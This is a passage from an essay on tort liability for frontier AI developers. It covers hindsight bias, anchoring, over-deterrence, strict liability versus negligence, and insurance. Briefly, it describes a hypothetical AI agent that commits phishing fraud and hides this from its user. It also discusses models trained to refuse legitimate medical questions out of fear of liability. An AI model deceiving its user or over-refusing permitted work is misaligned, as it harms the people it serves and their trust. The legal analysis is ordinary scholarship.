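The most thorough replication is *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, in which Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 people. In the first, participants read about a farmer who spent her flood-protection budget on her workers' kitchens. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children. People who read about the deaths thought the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent. But when other participants saw both versions, about four in five rated her negligence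 the same in each. So most people do not believe that the outcome should affect this judgment, but it does when they see only one version.

### Judges and other professionals

Trying cases without a jury would not reliably remove hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested federal magistrate judges with a case in which a trial court had penalized a prisoner for repeating a failed claim. They told each judge one of three results of the prisoner's appeal and asked which result had been most likely. Guthrie (2007), in *Misjudging*, reports the answers of 165 judges. Of those told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% said they would have predicted that result, compared with 27.8% and 40.4% of those told of the other two results.

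Predicting an appeal differs from judging negligence, and the evidence on judges is mixed. Guthrie notes that W. Kip Viscusi found little hindsight bias among judges at a law-and-economics conference. But Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case in 2016, and those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and more often found the defendant negligent. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* adds that the judges were young, with one to eight years' experience. When the researchers asked only whether some kind of harm had been foreseeable, knowing the outcome made no significant difference.

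Judges also struggle to ignore what happened after an accident. American courts do not let a plaintiff use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage improvements. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave Ohio judges a case about an exploding petrol can. None of the judges who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable, but 25% of those who also read about a later recall letter did, even though a court had excluded the letter from evidence. If an AI developer patched its model after a disaster, judges could likewise become more likely to hold it liable, especially if the patch had been in the news.

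### How the bias changes a developer's choices

In the opening testing example, one round of testing was the best choice for society, because a second round would cost another $4 million and reduce expected harm by only $2 million. If jurors triple the probabilities in hindsight, they will think the second round would have saved $6 million, and they will judge a developer careless for testing only once. The developer would then expect to pay $8 million if it tested once, but $7 million if it tested twice and avoided liability. It would therefore buy the second round, which costs $2 million more than the harm it prevents. Kamin and Rachlinski warn of this kind of overspending.

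A more extreme bias would do less damage here. If jurors held the developer liable even after two rounds of testing, negligence would work like strict liability, and the developer would go back to one round.

Hindsight bias can lead a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt to take less care. Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence deters such a developer better than strict liability depends on juries clearing developers that took reasonable care. In his example, the developer with $5 billion will pay for the advanced safety regime only if it expects that regime to give it more than a 60% chance of being cleared after a catastrophe, assuming that it would certainly be held liable under the basic regime. In the drawbridge experiment, 76% of the students who judged beforehand thought the city could reasonably do without the operator, but only 43% of those who judged afterwards cleared the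 city. If the developer's chance of being cleared fell in the same way, it would choose the basic regime, and the expected harm to the public would rise from $1 billion to $2 billion.

These percentages are only illustrative, because we can't infer a jury's verdict from the votes of individual students. But they show why hindsight bias is a more serious problem for Ramakrishnan's proposal than for Weil's, at least when it comes to compensation.

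### Agreement on blame, disagreement on dollars

Even jurors who agree that a company behaved outrageously may set very different punitive damages. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Participants largely agreed on how outrageous each defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards, and those of simulated juries, were much more erratic. The researchers attribute this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit. Two jurors who both want a severe punishment might choose $1 million and $50 million.

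*Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues, 2002) describes two Alabama trials in which a single judge presided over identical cases against BMW. The jury set punitive damages at $4 million in one trial and at zero in the other. Alabama's highest court later halved the $4 million award, and the US Supreme Court overturned the reduced award in *BMW v. Gore*.

Such stories can mislead because many collections of verdicts depend on reports from the lawyers involved. According to *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, studies have found that these collections over-represent plaintiffs' victories, although a 2011 comparison with court data found no significant bias on that point. Scholars also disagree about what follows from the experiments. Richard Lempert, a professor of law and sociology at the University of Michigan, called one article on punitive damages a "failure of a social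 science case for change". Viscusi and Hastie (2002) replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* that he had misdescribed their research.

Weil's formula for near-miss damages would remove one cause of erratic awards. Jurors would not have to convert their outrage into dollars, because the award would follow from the expected cost of the catastrophe. But they would have to choose a probability, which is nearly as hard for rare disasters, since a juror who thinks the risk was "small" could mean 2% or 0.002%.

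The lawyers' numbers would probably influence that choice. In a near-miss trial, one side would talk about a trillion dollars and the other about one chance in a million, and people tend to stay close to the first number they hear, an effect called anchoring. In one study that Guthrie describes, mock jurors awarded about $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000 and nearly $300,000 when the lawyer asked for $500,000 in the same case. In another, where the anchor was a legal limit on punitive damages, jurors told of a $100,000 limit awarded an average of $1.5 million in total damages, and those told of a $50 million limit awarded $22.6 million. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues also suggests that anchoring affects legal decisions, though it may exaggerate the effect because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

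### Ball's objection to courts

Ball argues that judges and juries are poorly suited to the increasingly technical questions that liability cases raise, and that society should not leave decisions about advanced AI to whichever judges and jurors happen to get the case. He also doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies take more precautions.

The experiments on hindsight support only part of this. The students in the drawbridge experiment did not need technical expertise, because the judge had told them the costs and worked out the 10% threshold, and they had sixty years of river records. Knowing about the flood still changed their answers. Hindsight would probably bias an expert tribunal too, since researchers have found the same bias in surgeons and other doctors judging medical cases.

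Jurors' lack of expertise is a separate weakness, and it can help developers. If jurors cannot tell a serious safety test from a superficial one, a developer with impressive paperwork may convince them that it took reasonable care. Weil replies that juries can rely on the parties' experts, as they do in other specialized cases. That is a reasonable answer for many questions in a negligence trial. A jury does not need to understand neural networks to decide whether OpenAI cut months of planned testing to a week, as the Raine family alleges. Ball's objection is much stronger when a jury must estimate the probability that a model would have caused a trillion-dollar disaster.

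### Avoiding the question of care

Strict liability is the simplest way to avoid hindsight bias. If the developer must pay no matter how careful it was, the jury has no reason to ask how likely the harm looked beforehand. This answers the objection well for compensatory damages, and it strengthens Weil's argument that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence.

But other parts of the proposals raise the question again. Near-miss punitive damages depend on how large the catastrophic risk should have looked at deployment, so a jury has to make the judgment that hindsight distorts. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes developers that publish a model's weights liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, and almost anything can seem foreseeable once it has happened. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine goes further and lets jurors infer carelessness from what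 the model did.

Jurors can be right to infer carelessness from an accident. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts and scholars have concentrated on keeping outcomes away from jurors, although a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance of causing an accident, while the other half are careless and have a 4% chance. Four in five accidents will come from careless developers, so a juror who ignored the accident when judging a developer's care would be ignoring relevant evidence.

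Weil is right that a jury learns from the failure, but jurors must not use what they learn to judge how dangerous the system should have looked beforehand. This is hardest when the disaster is unprecedented. Suppose half the experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and half at one in a million, and then it happens. Jurors can rightly conclude that the first group was almost certainly closer to the truth, but they must ignore that conclusion when they decide whether it was reasonable for the developer to believe the second group.

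### Warnings, experts and separate trial stages

Warnings alone have done little to reduce hindsight bias in jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge tell half of the students in their trial group to consider how events could have turned out differently, and remind them at the end that hindsight is always 20/20. Of the students who were warned, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who were not.

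Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suspected that such warnings come too late. He recruited 132 people online and warned half of them about hindsight bias before they learned anything about the case. On average, those who were warned put the chance that the defendant's behaviour would cause injury at 41.9%, compared with 56.0% for those who were not. This is promising, but everyone in the study knew the outcome when they judged the case, so 41.9% could still be too high or too low. The timing would also be hard to reproduce after an AI catastrophe, because jurors would have learned about it from the news long before the trial.

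Kneer and Skoczeń tested three other remedies using the same story. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more harshly people judged the farmer when the flood had killed someone.

| What participants did or heard | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the story only | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
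| Read both possible endings, then learned which was real | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Heard an expert put the risk of a flood at 5% | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Once the expert had given a figure for the risk, the outcome had no clear effect on judgments of negligence, but it still affected blame and punishment. More than half the participants put the risk above 5%, even though the expert had just told them what it was. No other expert disputed that figure, whereas in a trial over an AI catastrophe each side would bring experts, whose estimates might differ a thousandfold. Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that evidence of this kind should reflect a scientific consensus, which does not exist for catastrophic AI risk.

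Considering other outcomes reduced the bias in this experiment, but Conklin reports that the method made no difference in an earlier study of practising state judges.

Another remedy is to divide the trial. Jurors would first decide whether the defendant was careless, and would hear about the injuries only if they found that it was. Defendants win more often when courts split trials, though studies disagree about whether splitting them reduces hindsight bias. Jurors can guess from the trial itself that something went wrong, and an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage. Jurors also mix up liability and damages. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury, which should affect only the damages, to decide whether the defendant was liable.

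Splitting the trial would be useless for a famous catastrophe, because no court could find jurors who had not heard of it. It might work better for an obscure near miss. A court could ask experts to estimate the catastrophic risk from the records the developer had at deployment, without telling them what the model later did. But Weil wants whoever estimates the risk to use the failure to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, and they could not do that without knowing about the failure.

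Evidence that the developer followed recognized safety standards may be more useful. Jurors can decide whether it ran a required test without estimating a probability. But they may also decide that the standard itself was too low, and hindsight bias can affect that judgment too. Ball's proposed safe harbour would prevent this by making compliance a defence, but it would protect developers from suit even if the standards were poor. There may also be no standard for new kinds of risk.

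### The catastrophe that did not happen

The difference between judgments made before and after an event does not show which are mistaken. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge a possible "foresight bias", in which people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized. In their experiment, the students who judged beforehand were probably closer to the truth. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years, or about 8%, and a flood would also have required something to block the bridge. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so when jurors rate a risk higher than the developer did, the developer may have been wrong.

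In a near-miss case, hindsight could make jurors too lenient. They would know that the catastrophe did not happen, and people tend to think that whatever did not happen was never likely. Only 27.8% of the judges who believed that the appeal court had cancelled the prisoner's penalty said they would have expected the court to uphold it. Conklin describes a similar worry in antitrust law, where a company can be liable for trying to monopolize a market. If the attempt failed, jurors may conclude that it never came close to succeeding.

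In Weil's clinical trial case, the hundred sick participants would make the system's deception seem predictable to jurors, but the absence of a wider disaster would make a catastrophe seem far-fetched. The experiments on floods and railroads did not test a case in which a small harm happened and a much larger one did not, so they cannot show which effect would be stronger.

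## Over-deterrence and chilled innovation

Liability could discourage conduct that society should want, even if courts measured every harm correctly. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes, but collects only part of the benefit, will engage in too little of that conduct.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its chatbot should answer detailed medical questions. The feature would earn the developer $20 million. Even with reasonable care, wrong answers would cause an expected $30 million of harm. But some users would catch a disease early, which is worth far more to them and their families than the price of a subscription.

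| Benefits the developer cannot charge for | Society's gain or loss | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | Gain of $40 million | Withholds the feature | Offers it |
| $5 million | Loss of $5 million | Withholds the feature | Offers it |

Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by offering the feature, so it withholds the feature in both cases, which is the wrong choice in the first. Under negligence, if the court examines only the developer's precautions, the developer makes $20 million by offering the feature, so it does so in both cases, which is the wrong choice in the second.

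The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. A developer that captured that share but paid for all the harm it caused, as strict liability requires, would turn down any project whose benefits were less than about 45 times its expected harm. Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy after competitors had copied the inventions, so it may not fit a particular AI model.

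In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, Hylton (2008) uses two tests to choose between strict liability and negligence. They are whether an activity has external benefits and whether the people involved endanger each other about equally. Strict liability suits blasting, which puts one-sided risks on strangers and brings them little benefit, while negligence suits driving, where most people both create the risk and bear it. Hylton argues that these tests explain why American law applies strict liability to certain activities and not as the general rule.

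Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI may endanger the public in a way that the public does not endanger them, which favours strict liability. But general-purpose technology is especially likely to benefit third parties, which favours negligence. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought strict liability more likely than negligence to suppress useful AI, but left open the best mix of the two. One of them, Ramakrishnan, has since made benefits to third parties a central part of his case for negligence.

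### A product with countless uses

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. He also imagines a model that makes it easier to send email, which a criminal uses to spread malware to more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result.

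Unlike the maker of driving software, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot anticipate most of the ways people might misuse it, which also makes the risk harder to insure. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a company that makes non-defective components for other companies' defective products. California's highest court declined to hold such companies liable in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), partly because it doubted that they could insure against dangers they could not know about.

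Ramakrishnan worries less that liability will make developers abandon AI than that it will change how their models behave. A developer can train its model to be more or less forthcoming about safe doses of a common medicine. If it must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far more often than is good for patients. He notes that Anthropic's published principles for its models contrast useful frankness with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Liability could also push developers away from consumers, some of whom have mental illnesses, and towards business customers who are equally profitable but less likely to sue.

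Open release adds a benefit that is especially hard to charge for. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. If publishing its weights enabled attacks that caused $200 million in damage but prevented others that would have caused $500 million, a strictly liable developer would pay for the damage and earn nothing for the prevention. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 statement by the US cybersecurity agency that security experts generally think open-source security tools do more good than harm. He accepts that nobody yet knows whether this holds for AI.

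These are good arguments against making developers pay for everything that anyone does with a model, but the proposals under debate are narrower. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would not cover the cryptocurrency thief or the malware sender, because both intended their crimes. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities with phishing emails and hides this from the user. The bill would make the developer liable for the fraud, which the user neither intended nor could have foreseen.

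The medical example is harder for Weil to answer. A chatbot that gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis has done what its user asked, and its developer may have been careful. If the patient dies, strict liability would make the developer pay for the death without crediting it for the patients the same feature saved.

### Paying for the benefits separately

Shavell and Weil reply that governments should reward wider benefits directly. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell gives the example of a company whose blasting causes $5,000 of harm per job and brings $1,000 of benefits to outsiders. The price of each job should rise by the difference, $4,000. Strict liability raises it by $5,000, while negligence does not raise it at all. If the company is strictly liable and receives a $1,000 subsidy for each job, the price rises by $4,000.

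Shavell concedes that without a subsidy, either strict liability or negligence might be better. If demand for blasting falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss to society grows with the square of the pricing error. Strict liability misprices blasting by $1,000 and negligence by $4,000, so negligence causes sixteen times the loss. The losses would be equal if the outside benefits were $2,500, half the harm, and negligence would be better if the benefits were larger.

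Shavell thinks the objection is mistaken when an activity has no outside benefits. If the activity shrinks because the people who profit from it must pay for the harm it causes, some of it was not worth doing. Weil applies this reasoning to AI. He argues that letting developers impose uncompensated risks makes sense only if charging them would lose more in public benefits than it saved in harm, and if governments had no better way to reward those benefits. Congress has already allocated billions of dollars in grants, tax credits and other support. Weil calls unpaid harm a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy" for innovation.

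The criticism is fair. Under negligence, the hidden subsidy equals the harm that remains after reasonable care, so it is largest for the most dangerous activities, whether or not they benefit anyone else.

Ramakrishnan has two objections to relying on subsidies. First, he doubts that officials could measure the benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Second, he argues that even a generous general subsidy would leave a developer with the same reason to refuse a particular request.

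Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask a model for a program that scans a computer network for weaknesses will use it for an attack that does $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is then $5 per answer. Each answer is worth $20 to the average user, but the developer earns only ten cents from it. Society gains $15 when the model answers, while a strictly liable developer that expects victims to trace every attack loses $4.90. A billion-dollar research grant would not change this, because the developer keeps the grant whether its model answers or refuses. To correct the incentive, the government would have to pay the developer the $19.90 of benefit per answer that it does not collect. The payment would have to be different for every other kind of request.

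Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument here. Shavell's subsidy works because blasting jobs are much alike and an official can count them. Nobody could run such a scheme for billions of different conversations. Competition would partly substitute for the subsidy, since users who are refused too often may cancel their subscriptions, which costs the developer much more than ten cents. But a developer still has no reason to consider benefits to people who aren't its customers.

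A negligence rule would also cause some unnecessary refusals, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that judges dismiss many weak misuse claims early, by ruling that the developer had no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. He would still allow some misuse claims. For example, he thinks a user's family should sometimes be able to sue if a model gave the user information about suicide methods and the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected the user's distress.

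### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan objects that the line is hard to draw. The rule would presumably cover a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, but he asks whether it should also cover one that can find flaws in sophisticated software, or one that can find them only in simple software. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh each capability's risks against the reasons for releasing it, which a negligence court would do anyway.

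Dangerous capabilities may also become common. Once many companies offer models that can find software flaws, one more release may add little danger and help defenders considerably. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability, which accounts for neither effect, would become less attractive as such models spread.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids the problem of classifying capabilities by covering only harms above a certain size. The developer of the programming tutor would owe nothing for the stolen cryptocurrency, and the developer of the medical chatbot would owe nothing for one patient's death. The bill therefore would not cover most of Ramakrishnan's everyday examples.

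A company that openly released a model for finding software flaws could owe billions if someone used it in one successful attack on a power grid, even if the model had also helped engineers prevent ten others. Negligence law would let the company argue that the release did more good than harm, but jurors would struggle to judge this. They would know all about the successful attack but have no list of the ones the model had helped prevent, so they might undervalue its benefits.

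Liability could also discourage developers from adding safety measures. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) criticizes a rule that makes manufacturers strictly liable when a product fails to do what they plainly intended. An ordinary device malfunctions when it does not meet its specifications. But developers often give an AI safety measure a goal such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful message that gets through is a malfunction, however well they designed the filter. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because a developer becomes liable for the failures of a filter it could have left out.

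Ramakrishnan's own malfunction doctrine is open to the same criticism, since one of his tests is whether a model acted against its developer's specific intentions. But a developer could rebut the inference of carelessness by showing that it had designed its filter well.

### Whether negligence can reach the release itself

In the second row of the medical example, the chatbot feature does more harm than good, but the developer still offers it under a negligence rule. Weil doubts that a court would find the release itself negligent. If Ramakrishnan is right that a court could, a developer would have to pay for releases that did more harm than good, and a negligence rule could lead to the right decision in both rows.

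*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* supports Weil on a related point, arguing that the usual negligence test does not reliably control people's choice between more and less risky ways of doing the same thing. Weil's driver who chooses an SUV over a lighter car is one example. A developer makes a similar choice when it builds a general agent where a narrower tool would have done.

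Ramakrishnan concedes that the law has this gap for drivers. If a truck driver takes a longer route to the shops for the scenery and hits a pedestrian, few judges would let a jury decide that the detour was not worth the risk. He attributes this to a social convention that people may drive where they like. No such convention allows a company to release an AI system that might behave dangerously in ways it cannot predict. He also argues that the distinction between care and activity depends on how a decision is described. A developer can be said to have released too many models or to have been careless in releasing this one, and he finds the second description more natural.

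Jurors are unlikely to insist on the distinction. California's standard instructions ask jurors what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation, and do not mention activity levels. Judges are more likely to insist on it. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, they may consider ruling that there is no duty when a plaintiff argues that it was careless to make a product at all. Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would rule that way for a model that stole property or urged a child to commit suicide.

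He is probably right about those cases, but they involve conduct so bad that jurors don't need to compare costs and benefits carefully. In the second row, the feature brings $25 million of benefits, counting the developer's profit, and causes $30 million of harm. To find the developer negligent, a jury would have to add up small benefits to many patients who never appear in court, and get the total right to within a fifth. Negligence can plausibly deter releases that are clearly unjustified, but it will miss many whose harms only slightly exceed their benefits, and Weil's argument for strict liability is strongest for those.

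The same difficulty weakens Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence protects useful activities better than strict liability does. Under negligence, a court can spare a beneficial release and condemn a harmful one only if it can estimate the benefits of each. Strict liability does not require that estimate, but it deters worthwhile releases whenever the benefits developers cannot capture are large enough.

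### What happened in other industries

Product liability does not always reduce innovation. In a 1993 article, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' product liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability costs went with more innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. They estimated that liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15% for the average company in the sample. One reason is that companies can reduce their liability by designing safer products. But companies with unusual products may both do more research and attract more lawsuits, so this comparison cannot show whether liability caused the extra research.

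Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found more evidence of this effect in medicine. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they compared patents from 1985 to 2005 by inventors living in states with and without caps on malpractice damages for losses such as pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower where caps applied, the opposite of what would be expected if liability chilled innovation. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes injuries less likely, so capping damages reduces demand for it. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that the difference was greatest in specialties with frequent claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics.

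Doctors are customers for new instruments, so holding them liable can affect the demand for inventions. Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* instead examines lawsuits against the makers of medical devices. Being sued changed what companies worked on more than how much they invented. They introduced fewer new products of the kind at issue, but they did not introduce fewer products of other kinds or file fewer patents. Their devices also appear to have become safer.

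The clearest evidence of a chilling effect comes from *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022). Around 1990, patients who had received faulty jaw implants began to sue Du Pont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. The implants' manufacturer had gone bankrupt. Du Pont won nearly all the cases, at great expense, and then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers faced similar risks over silicone breast implants. Galasso and Luo found that innovation in implants fell sharply, with no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials special protection in 1998.

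Du Pont earned very little from supplying materials for implants compared with what lawsuits could cost it, and its accounts did not include the benefits to patients. It stopped supplying materials for implants and continued the rest of its business. An AI developer could likewise stop its model from answering medical questions while continuing to build more powerful models.

Childhood vaccines are an even better example of uncaptured benefits, because each vaccinated child also protects others. The Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that families filed nine lawsuits against the makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

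Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who says the protection "revitalized the vaccine marketplace". Liability had clearly threatened the supply of a very useful product. However, later research cast doubt on whether the vaccine had caused many of the brain injuries that families blamed on it. Manufacturers therefore faced claims for harm they may not have caused, as well as bearing the cost of benefits that went to others. Better rules of proof might have solved part of the problem without limiting liability for injuries the vaccine did cause.

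Small aircraft are a more ambiguous case. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, many of which concerned aircraft that were decades old. In 1994, Congress barred most claims against manufacturers once a small aircraft was more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed making the piston-engined aircraft it had abandoned in 1986, and by 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 aircraft a year, still less than a sixth of the 1978 level. Recessions, tax changes and a large stock of used aircraft had also hurt sales, and the economy boomed in the late 1990s.

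The 1994 law also let economists test whether liability had made flying safer. In a 2012 article, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of the law's age limit. Accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed the limit, apparently because owners and pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer took more care. This result depends on potential victims being able to protect themselves, and strangers who might die in an AI-assisted pandemic have no comparable way to do so.

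### The general case against product liability

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argued that for many widely sold products, liability costs more than it is worth. Companies already have reasons to sell safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards, so lawsuits add little safety. Health insurance already pays for many injuries, and roughly a dollar goes to legal and administrative costs for each dollar that victims receive through liability. The few studies that Polinsky and Shavell found, on small aircraft, cars and vaccines, gave no clear sign that liability had reduced accidents.

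In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that the evidence was too thin to support such a sweeping conclusion, and that markets and regulators often miss dangers that lawsuits expose. They also objected to judging liability only by accidents prevented and money spent, because one of its purposes is to let injured people hold a company to account.

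Shavell doubts the value of product liability but wants strict liability for more dangerous activities, mainly because different people get hurt. Buyers can punish a company that injures its own customers, but passers-by have no such power over a company that blasts rock. Weil makes the same distinction for AI. Users harmed by a chatbot can switch to a competitor, while third parties have, in his words, "no market leverage". The argument in *The Uneasy Case* therefore applies fairly well to a chatbot that gives its subscribers bad advice, but poorly to catastrophes, whose victims would mostly be third parties. It also depends on regulators already supervising the product.

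### Investment and competition in frontier AI

Vaccine makers left a market with small sales and growing legal costs, but frontier developers have far more to gain by staying in theirs. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that large American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. If together they created a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, paying for that risk in full would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.14% of their spending. At one chance in a hundred, it would cost $10 billion, or 1.4%. Neither sum would stop the industry. Weil calls worries about chilled innovation "overstated" because, if AI is as promising as its supporters believe, companies will still invest in it after paying for its risks.

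This addresses the fear that liability would end frontier research, but not Ramakrishnan's main concern. Du Pont was also rich. A developer can spend $100 billion on new data centres and still decide that answering medical questions isn't worth the legal risk.

Smaller companies have less revenue to cover such risks, and critics say they would also suffer most from a patchwork of state laws. The effect of liability also depends on how optimistic developers are. Suppose three companies could each earn $100 million from a release that carries $300 million of expected harm. One estimates the harm correctly, one puts it at $900 million, and the third puts it at $50 million. Strict liability would deter the two careful companies, and only the overconfident third would go ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues an item tends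 to win the auction.

Competition from abroad has a similar effect. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights may have little to fear from an American court, so American users could turn to its model when domestic ones refuse to help. The public would then lose some benefits of the American model without avoiding all the harm. Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve this problem. He suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but doubts it is feasible.

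Over-deterrence also becomes less likely as the harm grows, because of the judgment-proof problem. The developer in the earlier example, with $5 billion in assets, would pay at most 2.5% of the damage from a $200 billion catastrophe. If it also captured 2.5% of its model's benefits, the two errors would cancel out, and it would release the model only when the total benefits exceeded the expected harm. If it captured 10% of the benefits, it would take too many catastrophic risks even under strict liability. For ordinary injuries, such as one patient's death, the developer can pay in full, so no shortfall in liability offsets the benefits it fails to capture.

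Weil's near-miss damages would charge developers for catastrophic risk. The more fully they did so, the more likely a developer that captured only a small share of its model's benefits would be to withhold releases that would leave the public better off.

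## Whether insurers would make developers safer

Weil doesn't rely on courts alone to collect for catastrophic risk. He would also make developers carry liability insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has called for compulsory cover too, modelled on nuclear power, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

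An insurer has money that the developer lacks. It also charges a premium every year, so the developer has to pay now for the risk of a disaster that may never happen. Because the insurer would lose money in a disaster, it has a reason to inspect the developer and insist on precautions.

The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Suppose an insurer pays once the developer's assets have run out. The table adds up the cost of precautions, the premium and the developer's own expected loss.

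| Insurance | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $60 million | $75 million | $205 million | Basic |
| $2 billion, premium equals expected payout | $80 million | $85 million | $207 million | Basic |
| $20 billion, premium equals expected payout | $260 million | $175 million | $225 million | Advanced |
| $20 billion, premium fixed at $100 million | $160 million | $175 million | $305 million | Basic |

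Insurance can lead this developer to buy the advanced precautions only if the premium varies with the risk and the cover exceeds $3 billion. If the premium is the same whatever the developer does, even $20 billion of cover affects only how much victims receive.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, which economists call moral hazard. If the possible harm were $10 billion and an insurer paid all of it for a fixed premium, the developer would have no financial reason to take precautions. Trout notes that Weil would limit this danger by having the insurance pay only after a developer has used up its own assets.

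Insurance can't make up for a weak liability rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the working group's draft, warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer pays only what courts order, which can be less than the harm its customer causes. In the electricity example, victims had only a 10.5% chance of winning under negligence, so a $10 million safeguard would save a perfectly informed insurer just $6.3 million in claims, too little to fund a discount that would pay for the safeguard.

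### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against cyberattacks. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked, and charge lower premiums to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little to improve security, and they expect the same of insurance for AI.

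Cyber insurers began with very little data. Companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, so most early policies covered only data breaches. Attackers also kept changing their methods. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums to keep up with the claims.

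Insurers also struggled to tell secure companies from insecure ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Proper inspections required expensive experts, and they annoyed customers, who could switch to a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, as in the last row of the table, so spending more on security did little to lower a company's premium.

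Insurers also didn't always know which measures to demand. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case a plaintiff obtained the report. This protected the customer in court but deprived the insurer of information it needed to prevent the next attack. Insurance had strengthened the same incentive to stay ignorant that Wagner found among chemical companies.

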